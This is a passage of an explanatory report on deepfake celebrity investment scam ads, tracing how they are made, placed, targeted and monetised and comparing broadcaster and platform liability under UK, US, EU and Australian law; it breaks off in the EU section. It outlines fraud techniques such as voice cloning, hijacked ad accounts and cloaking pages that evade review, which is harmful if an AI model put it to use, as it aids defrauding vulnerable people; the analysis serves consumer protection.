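# Deepfake celebrity investment scam ads: why platforms and broadcasters face different liability

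## How a fake celebrity investment ad reaches people and takes their money

A deepfake celebrity investment scam ad is a paid online advertisement in which a well-known person appears to recommend a fake investment. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Fraudsters buy the ad space from platforms, which are companies such as Meta (owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), Google and X that sell ads on services where other people post content. A broadcaster, meaning a licensed television or radio company that chooses and transmits its programmes and ads, would face its regulator and the courts if it carried the same ad, but a platform often would not. This difference in legal responsibility is the liability gap. Whether to close it depends on what happens from the making of the ad to the last payment,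 and on who handles each step.

*How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025), an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, follows one victim through most of those steps. Karen (a pseudonym) is a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast who had been unable to work because of ill health. In February 2025 she noticed a Facebook ad in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and the broadcaster Piers Morgan appeared to discuss investment bonds. Later that day she saw a second video, in which the consumer finance journalist Martin Lewis appeared to promote the same bonds. She took both for news stories, entered her contact details, and lost £2,350.

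### Making the video

These ads are usually made from genuine footage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024) traced one fake Starmer ad to a speech about an energy proposal that he had given in Scotland the previous summer. Voice-cloning software needs a sample of the speaker, and a second program redraws the mouth to fit the new words, so people with hours of clean recordings in public archives are easy to fake. The network behind that ad took clips from broadcasters in Britain, Ireland, Italy, France, Hungary, Poland, Germany and the Netherlands and tailored its videos to each country. British viewers were shown a supposed government initiative, while viewers in the EU saw Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and a "European Partnership" whose website offered €300 a day for every €300 invested.

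These ads began featuring politicians fairly late. Fenimore Harper's *Over 100 Deep-Faked Rishi Sunak Ads Found on Meta’s Advertising Platform* (2024) documented what appeared to be the first widespread paid campaign with a deepfake of a British political figure. The media research firm found 143 ads that ran between 8 December 2023 and 8 January 2024, while Sunak was prime minister. They promoted "Quantum AI", a sham trading platform whose earlier ads had featured Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Martin Lewis.

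One of the Sunak scripts prepares viewers for nearly everything that follows. A cloned BBC newsreader first claims that Sunak has been secretly earning "colossal sums" from a project meant for ordinary citizens. The fake Sunak replies that he was only testing the app before the public got it. He says the minimum deposit is 200, forecasts monthly profits of 25,000 to 50,000, and warns that only 100,000 places exist. He adds that a specialist will help people install the software once they have registered. In a version from December, the voice tells viewers to wait for a call from a manager. Viewers who have heard this will not find a stranger's phone call odd, because a prime minister seemed to tell them to expect it.

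Fraudsters used celebrities this way before they had the technology to fake their speech. *Down the Bitcoin Funnel*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), described the same route built on fake news stories, with invented endorsements from the singer Adele and the footballer Marcus Rashford. AI made the endorsements more vivid and easier to vary.

### Getting past the platform's review

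To place the video, the fraudster needs an advertiser account, and often uses somebody else's. Fenimore Harper found the Sunak ads on 75 different Facebook pages, including those of a film production company in São Paulo and a printing firm in Bangladesh. Both looked like real businesses, which suggested that someone had stolen their advertising credentials. The money for the ads came from 23 countries. In the campaign that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism studied, fraudsters also appeared to have taken over "verified" pages of political organisations and figures in Bolivia, India, Mexico and Brazil.

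A hijacked account keeps its old posts, payment history and perhaps a badge, so checks that look for suspicious new accounts tend to pass it. Fraudsters also open new accounts, run ads on each until the platform bans it, and then open another. Ramsey, in *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme*, described a page behind several 2026 ads. The page gave the address of an unrelated London company and had 69 positive reviews, of which 68 contained no words and 64 were posted on the same day.

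Before an ad runs, the platform's software checks the text, images and linked page against the company's rules, and sends some doubtful cases to human reviewers. Scam ads are hard to catch this way because a doctored clip shares most of its footage with a genuine one, and celebrities do endorse real products, so a famous face doesn't show whether an ad is fraudulent. Fraudsters also use cloaking, which hides the scam page from the platform. Their web server inspects each visitor's internet address, device and browser. If these resemble the platform's own checking systems, the server returns a harmless page, such as a blog about household budgeting, and the reviewer approves that page. Ordinary users who tap the same ad are sent to the fraudulent one.

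Investigators have repeatedly found scam ads that passed review. In July 2025, Cavaglieri's colleagues came across fake Martin Lewis ads within minutes of opening Facebook. The ads came from an advertiser that had last posted in 2021, and they stayed up for two days. Meta had blocked many of the Quantum AI ads by the time the Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote about them, but new ones kept appearing. These findings are weak evidence of how often review fails overall, because an outsider sees only the ads that survived it. They do show that the people behind a banned account can keep advertising.

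### Auction and targeting

An approved ad must still win an auction before anyone sees it. Each time a person opens a feed, the platform automatically runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. On Meta's system, an ad's score is roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the viewer will take the action the advertiser wants, adjusted for the ad's quality. Suppose a real bank bids £20 for each completed form, and the system predicts that one viewer in a thousand will complete it. The bank's ad scores 2 pence. If a fraudster bids the same amount and the system predicts that three viewers in a thousand will complete the form, the fraudster's ad scores 6 pence and wins the slot. User complaints can lower an ad's score, but the formula does not measure whether the investment exists.

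Advertisers also choose whom to reach. *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, points out that scammers who buy ads get the same tools as real businesses for targeting people by age, interests or shopping habits. The platform's software then refines the targeting: if the first people to fill in the form are mostly retired and interested in savings, it shows the ad to more people like them. Nobody at the platform needs to know that the form is bait. This targeting is a large part of what the fraudster pays for, and a television spot can't match its precision because it goes to everyone watching.

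### From the click to the call

The Sunak ads led to a fake BBC News page. Newer campaigns do the same or link straight to a sales site. The sales site Ramsey examined made visitors watch an apparently AI-generated video before they could check whether any "available spots" remained and leave a name, email address and phone number.

Often the person who bought the ad is in business only to sell the details people enter in that form. OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans* drew on "Scam Empire", a joint investigation by news organisations into leaked call-centre files. It reports that affiliate marketers, who are freelance advertisers working on commission, run the fake endorsements, collect the contact details and earn a fee for each person who goes on to make a deposit. A Guardian report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue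 of harms involving AI, put the fee at $500 to $1,750, with the highest rates for people in rich countries, particularly the UK and Canada. Qurium (2025), a digital forensics group that worked on the leak, calculated that one network with call centres in Israel, Bulgaria, Cyprus and Ukraine paid its affiliates at least $11 million in twelve months.

The call centre's "conversion" department rings new contacts to try to secure a first deposit, and its "retention" department tries to extract more from those who pay. According to Qurium's *The Milking*, about one in 14 people who register makes a first deposit. Agents keep notes on their targets, and one note records that a target has a company and more than 150,000 Canadian dollars a year. When Which? staff submitted their own details to such a site, callers repeatedly pressed them to sign up for £200 to £250, with other calls audible in the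 background.

Karen's two callers said they were bond traders. They were polite and well informed, and told her that her money would be invested for about a week, after which she could withdraw any profit. She agreed to put in the equivalent of $250 with both, using a credit card from her bank, Halifax. She then found that she had to invest a little more to withdraw even her own money. The callers helped her open an account at Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had her install AnyDesk, a legitimate program for viewing and controlling a device remotely, which let them see how much she had left. They told her to transfer a further £2,000, all she had, before they could release the funds. One of them heard her sob and said he would help her, and she sent the money.

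Halifax warned Karen about scams when she made the transfers, but she went ahead. Which? reported that AnyDesk said scammers often coach victims to get around its own warnings. Karen went to the bank and the police only when the callers urged her to take out a loan. She recovered £350 from the card payments. Halifax at first refused to refund the rest because she had transferred it to an account in her own name, which the UK's mandatory reimbursement rules did not cover. It paid after Which? intervened. Meta, which had sold the ads, had no duty to contribute.

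Some schemes use real shares instead of a fake trading site. American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* describes one in which ads on Facebook and Instagram used the name and image of Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America strategist. The ads allegedly drew people into a WhatsApp group, where operators coached them to buy shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. As the price rose, the operators allegedly sold their own shares. Investors put their losses at more than $300 million.

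### What a campaign costs and what it needs to earn

Fenimore Harper could estimate the Sunak campaign's spending and reach because Meta publishes estimated ranges of both for political ads. At the top of those ranges, the buyers spent £12,929, about $16,500 at the time, and reached up to 462,000 people, or 2.8 pence a person. This figure is rough because it divides one upper estimate by another, but the figures for other campaigns are close to it. The 321 British ads that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted cost between £15,000 and £31,000 for as many as 1.2 million views, or 1.3 to 2.6 pence a view. Cavaglieri cites Fenimore Harper's research on a later month of fake Starmer ads, which cost £21,000 and reached up to 891,834 people, or 2.4 pence a person.

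Nobody outside the scheme knows what the Sunak ads earned, so these figures are only illustrative. At the £200 minimum, 65 depositors would cover the £12,929 spent on the ads, or about one in every 7,100 people reached. If each depositor lost as much as Karen did, six would cover it. Two would cover it if each lost £11,865, the average reported loss among people who told Which? they had encountered an investment scam online or on social media.

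An affiliate marketer who earns a commission of $500 to $1,750 per depositing victim needs about 10 to 33 such victims to recover the same spending. At the call centres' conversion rate of one in 14, that takes roughly 140 to 460 completed forms from an audience of several hundred thousand.

These break-even points cover only the advertising. The call centre also has to pay wages, and the affiliate's fee is larger than a first deposit of £250, so an operation on these terms loses money on people who pay once and stop. It needs some people to keep paying, which explains why the callers worked so hard to get more money from Karen after she had paid her first few hundred pounds. Qurium's *Scam Empire FAQ* reports totals of at least 32,000 people and $275 million for the two leaked groups, or about $8,600 per person.

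### What the loss figures count

In 2025, Americans reported to the FTC that they had lost $2.1 billion to scams that started on social media, up from $261 million in 2020. Investment scams made up $1.1 billion of the 2025 total, more than any other type, and often started with an ad or post offering to teach people how to invest. Scams of all types that started on Facebook accounted for $794 million, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same data.

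The Federal Bureau of Investigation collects complaints separately from the FTC. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 72,984 complaints of investment fraud with losses of $8.65 billion, the largest sum for any type of crime in the report. Losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud came to $7.2 billion. These totals include victims whom scammers first approached by text message or on a dating app, as well as those who answered an ad. Since one person can complain to both agencies, adding the FBI's figures to the FTC's would count some losses twice.

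Neither agency counts deepfake ads separately. The closest figure comes from the FBI, which labelled complaints where victims had noticed and mentioned AI. These included 4,356 investment cases with losses of $632 million, about 7% of all investment losses. The FBI takes the gap between that sum and the total as evidence that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some surely do not, but the gap would also appear if most investment fraud used no AI. The label also covers chatbot-written messages, not just cloned celebrities.

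In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) examined whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more harmful per person exposed. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found 13 entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. They estimated that the scams in the 2025 entries harmed between 23 and 970,166 people. They judged that both harm and exposure had probably grown, but could not tell which had grown faster, so they classed the trend as unclassifiable.

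Under-reporting makes every total too low. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. In Britain, the trade body UK Finance recorded £98 million of investment scam losses in the first half of 2025, up 55% on a year earlier, but did not separate out those that began with a fake celebrity. Celebrity deepfakes were the scam ads people reported most often in 2024 to the Advertising Standards Authority, which oversees British advertising, but that ranking does not measure losses. In the United States, reported losses to deepfake investment ads on social media could be at most the FTC's $1.1 billion, and nobody has measured what share of that figure they make up.

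### Whether viewers can tell

Many people cannot reliably recognise a deepfake, which weakens the case for leaving the matter to their own caution. Which? tested this in March 2026 with a sample of 514 adults, weighted to represent the UK population. Each person watched three videos drawn at random from a set of two real and two fake ones, and said which were real and which were fake. Seventy per cent made at least one mistake, including 21% who got only one right and 8% who got none.

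Participants did better than those numbers suggest. Pure guessing would produce at least one mistake in 87.5% of cases, and the published shares imply that participants judged about 64% of the clips correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They had some ability to spot fakes, but far too little to protect their savings. The test also differed from Karen's situation. Its two fakes were health and retail clips, one of them set around the pharmacy chain Boots, and neither used a celebrity to sell an investment. A familiar face might help viewers notice that something is off, or it might make them trust the clip more, and we can't tell which from this experiment. Participants also knew they were looking for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

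Specialists also had trouble identifying the fakes. A team at Kingston University ran eight fake videos through several detection tools and found only three conclusively fake. A second expert, who had time to check three of the eight, judged all three to be fake, although the Kingston team had identified them as real. Labels would have helped, but none of the videos that Which? (2026) found on Meta's platforms had one.

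### Three grades of responsibility

A company that carries such an ad can be in one of three legal positions towards a person who loses money to it. Publisher liability makes the company responsible for whatever it publishes, because it chose to run the ad, and not knowing about the fraud does not by itself excuse it. Knowledge-based liability makes it responsible only for what it knew or should have known. The company owes the victim nothing if nobody had reported the ad and nothing about the account looked wrong, but it could be liable if it ignored a complaint or if a page dormant for four years suddenly started selling investments. Immunity blocks the claim whatever the company knew. The best-known example is Section 230, the 1996 US law that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of content that others supply. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal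 prosecutions, as the law professor Eric Goldman told American Banker.

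## What a broadcaster answers for when it airs a fraudulent ad

A television station that airs a deepfake investment ad seldom has to repay viewers who lose money to it, even though it chooses its ads and so seems clearly to be a publisher. Viewers can usually claim from the station only if it knew of the fraud, should have recognised it, or vouched for the advertiser. Most of the pressure on the station comes before an ad airs, from checks on the ad and from the risk that a regulator will revoke its licence.

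Suppose a fraudster offers a station a thirty-second ad in which a deepfake of a news presenter recommends a trading app, promises a guaranteed return and asks viewers to leave a phone number on a website.

### Checks before broadcast in Britain

In Britain, ads on every television and radio service licensed by Ofcom, the communications regulator, must satisfy a code written by the Broadcast Committee of Advertising Practice (BCAP, 2010). The broadcaster is ultimately responsible for every ad it airs.

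Every ad must be cleared before it airs. Television ads are usually cleared by Clearcast, which reviews ads for the main commercial channels. An advertising agency normally sends Clearcast a script with evidence for its claims, answers questions about them, and later submits the finished film. Clearcast or the broadcaster must assess the evidence independently and keep it on file.

Clearcast would have to refuse this ad because of the cloned presenter alone. Television ads cannot feature anyone who regularly presents news or current affairs, even if the real presenter has agreed to take part. If the fraudster used a footballer instead, the broadcaster would need the footballer's permission, documents showing that the endorsement was genuine, and evidence for any factual claim about profits. Which? found that people are unreliable at recognising deepfakes, but none of these checks depends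 on recognising one. The advertiser still has to produce the celebrity's consent, and a call to the celebrity's agent would expose a forgery.

The finance section of the BCAP Code, *Financial products, services and investments*, sets further rules for investment ads. With some exemptions, a financial promotion (an invitation or inducement to engage in investment activity) can air only if a firm authorised to carry on financial business has communicated or approved it. An approving firm must satisfy the broadcaster that the final recorded version complies with the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The FCA does not vet ads in advance, so a firm approves the ad at the risk of its own authorisation, and the broadcaster confirms the approval. A fraudster could forge that approval, so a careful broadcaster would look the firm up on the FCA's public register and contact it directly.

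Claiming that the product falls outside financial regulation would not help the fraudster, because ads for unregulated investments can appear only on specialised financial channels or in specialised programmes. BCAP's *Broadcast restriction of ads for unregulated investments* (2025) clarified the scope of this restriction. BCAP reasons that short ads have no room for the detail such products need, and Clearcast's *NOG. 14. Financial services, products & investments* repeats this reasoning for advertisers. Radiocentre's *Investments & Spread-Betting* lists similar restrictions for radio. Radiocentre, the commercial radio industry's body, must clear every radio ad for investments centrally, and advertisers have to resubmit scripts it cleared more than six months ago.

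One BCAP rule bars ads from inviting people to send money without an intermediate stage at which they can get more information. The ads Karen answered only led her to enter her contact details, and the requests for money came later, by phone. The call centre is an intermediate stage of sorts, so a scam built this way could comply with the rule.

### Penalties after broadcast in Britain

A broadcaster that airs a fraudulent ad has broken the code even if a forged approval fooled everyone who checked it, because the ASA judges whether an ad misleads by its likely effect on consumers, not by what the advertiser intended. The ASA can make the broadcaster withdraw the ad immediately or suspend it during an investigation. For serious or repeated breaches, Ofcom can issue a formal warning, request a correction, impose a fine, or shorten, suspend or revoke the licence. A station that was fooled once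 despite careful checks would probably face little more than an order to withdraw the ad, while one that kept airing such ads could lose its licence. Fines go to the Treasury, so none of these penalties compensates viewers.

The ASA has less power outside broadcasting. Woods and Antoniou (2026) explain in *Advertising and the Online Safety Act 2023* that it cannot fine advertisers who break the non-broadcast code or force them to comply, and relies heavily on publicity and the industry's cooperation. It can ask media companies to withhold ad space from offenders. In broadcasting, the ASA deals with a company that needs a licence to stay in business, and it doesn't have to find the fraudster to get the ad off the air.

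The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also makes it a crime to communicate an investment promotion without authorisation or approval, unless an exemption applies. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A defendant has a defence if they reasonably believed an authorised firm had approved the ad, or if they took all reasonable precautions. A station that relied on a forged approval would therefore want good records of how it checked the document.

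A viewer who sued the station to recover the loss would have a weaker case. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the person who relied on it. Selling airtime to an advertiser would not ordinarily create that responsibility towards viewers.

### The American licence and the FTC Act

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, has described a similar duty in broader terms. In 1960 it told licensees to take all reasonable measures to eliminate false, misleading or deceptive advertising, and said they could not delegate this duty. In a 1961 notice, it added that stations should review advertising copy and take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves about every prospective advertiser's reputation, reliability and ability to keep its promises. The FCC restated both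 positions in *Adoption of Standards Designed to Eliminate Deceptive Advertising from Television* (1971), its response to a group of law students who wanted a binding code for television ads.

Under the 1961 notice, a station must be more careful once it has been warned. It should take particular care with ads that are the subject of an FTC complaint, even before the FTC makes a final decision. If it knowingly airs an ad after a final FTC order, the FCC may question whether the station is operating in the public interest, which is the FCC's basis for granting licences.

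These statements are more than half a century old, and they set a standard but don't show how often the FCC enforces it. In 1968 the FCC found a station's announcements contrary to the public interest because they told listeners they could win up to $1,000 in a contest when the odds were infinitesimal. But the station was promoting its own contest, so the case is weak evidence of how the FCC would treat a station that an advertiser had deceived.

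The Federal Trade Commission Act gives broadcasters some protection. The U.S. Code's *Dissemination of false advertisements* bans false ads for food, drugs, devices, services and cosmetics. A trading app would probably count as a service, but a fake bond is less clearly covered. Section 54 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* makes it a crime to break this ban with intent to defraud, but exempts broadcasters and publishers unless they refuse to give the FTC the advertiser's name and address. As worded, that condition covers only advertisers and agencies in the United States, so a station that sold time directly to a fraudster abroad could apparently keep the exemption without identifying the buyer.

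As the FCC pointed out in 1971, this exemption applies only to criminal penalties, and the FTC's separate power to prohibit deceptive practices has no exception for broadcasters. But the FTC has seldom used that power against them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Paid Placements Are Fake News, FTC Tells Fox Affiliate and Advertiser* describes a complaint in which the FTC identified a station that had allegedly failed to label a paid segment, but did not sue it. Holland & Knight's *FTC Policy Shift May Mean Pursuit of Media Companies for Deceptive Advertising* (2007) warned that the FTC might come to see some broadcasters as "hybrid entities" and give them the scrutiny it had traditionally reserved for ad agencies.

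### Negligence claims in the United States

American courts have usually held that a publisher owes nothing to readers who lose money through a fraudulent ad. In *Pittman v. Dow Jones & Co., Inc* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled on a suit by two investors who had lost $50,000 they deposited with a Texas institution. The institution had advertised "jumbo" interest rates in the Wall Street Journal and falsely claimed that the US government backed its deposits. Both sides accepted that the Journal had not known this was false and had made some effort to investigate the company.

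The judge in *Pittman* held that a newspaper has no duty to check the accuracy of its ads unless it undertakes to guarantee the products in them. In *Pressler v. Dow Jones & Co* (1982), the New York Appellate Division had already rejected a duty to investigate each advertiser. The judge in *Pittman* was concerned that the newspaper might have to cover much of the investors' $17 million in total losses, and that publishers would stop accepting ads that gave readers useful information. However, he noted that New York courts would hold a publisher liable if it ran a false ad maliciously or in reckless disregard of the consequences.

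In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a $4,375,000 award against a magazine for an ad it had printed. The "Gun for Hire" ad came from a self-described professional mercenary who promised discretion and said he would consider all jobs. A man hired him through the ad to murder a business partner, Richard Braun, and Braun's sons sued the magazine. The court held that the First Amendment allows compensatory damages against a publisher only if the ad itself makes a substantial danger to the public apparent without any investigation.

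The lack of a duty to investigate matters a great deal for investment fraud, because an ordinary negligence test could favour checking advertisers. Under Georgia law, which governed the case, the test is whether the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. Suppose, using invented figures, that checking an unfamiliar investment advertiser costs a station $300, one such advertiser in a hundred is a fraud, and each fraud costs viewers $100,000. The expected loss is then $1,000 per advertiser, so skipping the check looks careless. The Eleventh Circuit ruled out a duty to investigate because of its effect on lawful ads. A publisher earns little from any single ad compared with the damages it might have to pay, so it would tend to refuse anything doubtful.

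Under this test, it would be hard to sue a broadcaster over the deepfake presenter ad. The ad shows a familiar face recommending an app, and its most important falsehood is that the presenter ever said those words, which a broadcaster could not detect without investigating. The promised return might reveal the fraud. The European scam offered €300 a day for every €300 invested, which no honest investment could support, and a viewer's lawyer could argue that any sensible publisher would have seen this. But Braun concerned violent crime, and the Eleventh Circuit cited Pittman with approval, so it is unclear whether even an absurd promise of profit would be enough.

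Both cases involved print, but the Eleventh Circuit drew on a Supreme Court passage about what would warn "a reasonably prudent editor or broadcaster", so a television station could probably rely on the same protection. If so, a viewer generally cannot recover damages from a station for failing to look into an advertiser's reputation, even though the FCC expects it to.

### What the impersonated presenter can claim

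The real presenter could also sue because the ad falsely implies an endorsement. The Lanham Act, the main federal law on trademarks and false endorsement, allows such a claim. But if an innocent publisher ran the paid ad in a periodical or electronic communication, the presenter can obtain only a court order against running it in future. Courts have often treated a publisher as innocent unless it knew the ad was unlawful or recklessly ignored the risk. A station that keeps running the ad after the presenter has complained and sent proof will struggle to claim innocence and could have to pay damages.

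Deceived viewers cannot sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, because the Supreme Court limited those claims in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) to people with a commercial interest in reputation or sales.

### Australia's defence for publishers of ads

Australian television also relies on ClearAds, a service run by the commercial broadcasters' industry body, to review ads before they air and ask advertisers to support their claims.

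An Australian station that airs a fraudulent ad starts from a weaker legal position than an American one. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade even if nobody meant to mislead, and people who lose money because of it can claim damages. The Australian Consumer Law gives publishers of ads a defence, and the separate financial services statute has a matching one. To use either defence, the station must prove that publishing ads is part of its business, that it accepted this ad in the ordinary course of that business, and that it neither knew nor had reason to suspect that airing it would break the law.

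In Braun, the murdered man's sons had to show that the danger was apparent from the ad, whereas in Australia the station has to show that it had no reason for suspicion. A guaranteed high return or an untraceable advertiser might be such a reason. A complaint from the presenter would almost certainly make that defence fail. A viewer who could sue in either country would therefore have a better chance in Australia, though a station with good clearance records might still defeat the claim.

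The defence does little to protect a station that helps promote the investment in its own programmes. In 2009 the High Court of Australia ruled against Channel Seven Brisbane over current affairs stories about Wildly Wealthy Women, a mentoring programme for property investors. The stories contained misleading claims about the women who ran it. Australian law has a separate exemption for news organisations, but the station could not use it because it had broadcast the stories under an arrangement with the promoters.

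### Stations that vouch for the advertiser

American stations also sell airtime inside their own programmes, which makes it harder for viewers to tell who is recommending an investment. The Charlotte Ledger's *Fooled by ads that look like news* described one such segment on a local lifestyle show in North Carolina. The hosts interviewed a financial adviser for nearly five minutes, and one urged viewers to call him. A note disclosing his sponsorship appeared only for the first seven seconds. The station offered such segments at $1,995 each. Nine investors who had heard the adviser on local television and radio later sued him and his brokerage, but not the stations, over an investment he had recommended. He said the investment had looked solid and that he had lost money in it too.

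Other investors sued Cox Radio over an ad that promised growth of at least 12% a year (Media Confidential, 2017). The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that the funds behind the ad were a Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with later investors' money.

A larger case began in Chicago in June 2026, when investors brought a class action against the television station WGN, its owner Nexstar and several radio stations (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit*). They allege that Brandon Ellington, who called himself "Mr. Finance", used the broadcasts to take $15 million from hundreds of people by guaranteeing returns of 50% or 60%. He once boasted on air of having 272 commercials a day and 23 radio shows a week. State officials had already found that his company was running a "Ponzi-like scheme". ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago investment promoter defrauded dozens of clients* (2026) reported that he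 had pleaded guilty to bank fraud seventeen years earlier, which many clients said they had not known. In July, the state issued a cease-and-desist order against another venture he was promoting, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Illinois takes action against new business promoted by Chicago businessman* (2026).

The investors' lawyers drafted the claim with the usual protection for publishers in mind. Roush (2026) reported in *Chicago stations sued over link to “Mr. Finance”* that the investors accept that the broadcasters told audiences Ellington had paid for his segments. But they argue that the broadcasters also produced the segments, had their own presenters vouch for him, and kept promoting him after they knew or should have known about the fraud. If the investors can prove this, they have a way around Pittman, because the judge in that case left room for claims against a publisher that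 guarantees what it advertises.

WGN's hosts actually interviewed Ellington, but the presenter in a deepfake ad has recommended nothing. A station that only sold airtime for the ad would not itself have endorsed the investment, even if viewers thought its best-known presenter had. Viewers would have a stronger case if the station kept running the ad after the presenter complained.

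## What a platform answers for when it shows the same ad

Suppose the fraudster gives up on television and uploads the same ad, with its cloned presenter and guaranteed return, to Facebook or YouTube. In the United States, the platform can usually get a victim's lawsuit dismissed, even if it ignored the real presenter's complaint. In the EU and Britain, the platform loses its protection if it learns that the ad is illegal and fails to act. Australia gives platforms no special protection, but its courts have not yet decided how much a platform must know about a scam ad before it shares responsibility.

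### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of other people's content. This is an immediate obstacle for a victim who sues Facebook over the deepfake presenter. The fraudster supplied the video, and courts usually regard showing it, failing to check it or leaving it up as a publisher's decisions. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state law, so claims for negligence or under state consumer law tend to fail too.

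Section 230 makes no distinction between a paid ad and an unpaid post. A draft amendment from Senator Warner's office would remove the protection where a service has "accepted payment to make the speech available". The protection depends on the medium, not the type of company, so a television station can rely on it for an outside advertiser's video on its website, but not for the same video on air.

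Complaining to a platform does not change its legal position. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone posted fake ads that offered offensive T-shirts and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number, and similar posts kept appearing after he complained. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 blocked his claim. It reasoned that if complaints could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly and would be tempted to delete whatever anyone objected to.

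A federal court in California applied the rule to paid search ads in *Goddard v. Google, Inc* (2008). Jenna Goddard had sued Google over ads for allegedly fraudulent mobile phone subscriptions. She argued, among other things, that Google laundered money by accepting the advertisers' payments, and so competed unfairly under Californian law. As Goldman explains in *Lawsuit Over Google Ads for Mobile Services Dismissed Per 230*, the judge saw this as another attempt to hold Google liable for profiting from other people's wrongdoing, a theory courts had rejected many times. The exception for federal criminal law did not help her because her claim was private and civil.

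Goddard also relied on Google's advertising policy, which required these advertisers to disclose their prices and cancellation terms. The judge held that a rule for advertisers was not a promise to users that Google would enforce it. He dismissed the case but let her refile if she could show that Google had helped to create the ads.

Her second attempt concerned a tool that suggested search terms to advertisers. When an advertiser entered "ringtone", the tool suggested "free ringtone", a phrase she said fraudulent services used. Out-Law News' *Google's 'neutral' ad tool escapes fraud liability, says US court* reports the judge's answer that even if Google knew about fraud in the industry and still pushed the phrase, the tool was neutral because advertisers could accept or reject its suggestions. In *Google Not Liable for False Ads*, Goldman adds that the judge wanted Google out of the case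 quickly because long litigation would itself erode the protection. An early dismissal also usually means a platform doesn't have to hand over internal documents about what it knew.

### What Section 230 leaves open

A service loses its protection for content it helped create. The statute's definition of a content provider covers anyone responsible for the content "in whole or in part", and many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Goddard's claims failed this test. The Ninth Circuit had found a material contribution in 2008, when it ruled against Roommates.com, a housing website that required users to answer questions about characteristics such as their sex and sexual orientation.

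*Goddard* is a trial court's ruling on short text ads, so it does not settle how the test applies to a platform whose software selects the audience or rewrites the ad, which is still in dispute. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that a consumer group argues Section 230 does not give Meta sweeping immunity, while Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that a California judge found Meta's arguments for dismissing another case "very compelling".

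Victims can also try to base a claim on something the platform said or did. Goldman points to an earlier ruling that eBay could be liable for its own marketing statements even if other people's conduct made them untrue. According to the Congressional Research Service, plaintiffs have had more success with claims that a service failed to warn them of a danger. A victim who could show that Facebook had promised to screen out investment fraud might get further than Goddard did.

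The exception for intellectual property is more useful to the presenter. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, sued Facebook over a dating ad that used her photo without permission. In 2021 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, let her case continue because it found that the exception covers her right under Pennsylvania law to control the commercial use of her image. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law, so the same claim could fail there.

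For an ordinary victim, suing a platform and suing a television station differ less than Section 230 alone would suggest, because a claim against a station would probably also fail under *Pittman* and *Braun*. The difference grows once somebody has warned the company. A station that recklessly kept airing the ad could owe damages, and the FCC could question its licence. A platform that did the same could still rely on Section 230, and it has no FCC broadcast licence.

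### The hosting exemption in the European Union

Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, a company that stores content for users is not liable for it while the company has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. If a victim claims damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it to stay protected. This hosting exemption leads to notice and takedown, in which a platform has to remove illegal content after someone reports it.

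Suppose YouTube starts running the deepfake ad on Monday, the presenter reports it on Tuesday with proof that she never recorded it, and YouTube leaves it up until Friday. A viewer who answered the ad on Monday probably has no claim against YouTube, even for money the call centre takes from him later, unless something else had already made the fraud apparent. A viewer who first saw the ad on Thursday has a better case. Under Article 16 of the DSA, a notice gives the platform knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality from it without detailed legal analysis. Even then, he needs a claim under national law, such as negligence, because losing the DSA's liability exemption does not by itself make YouTube liable.

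A platform can sell an ad and still qualify for the exemption. In *Google France v Louis Vuitton* (2010), a case about search ads for imitation goods, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that payment alone did not disqualify a host whose role was "merely technical, automatic and passive". Helping to write the ad would count against the host. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the same court held that a marketplace lost the exemption for offers it had helped sellers to present or promote.

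It is uncertain how courts would treat targeted ads. A platform that finds the viewers most likely to complete a scam form seems closer to eBay's position than to a passive host's. But in a 2021 case involving YouTube, the court held that automatically recommending videos did not show that the company knew particular videos were illegal.

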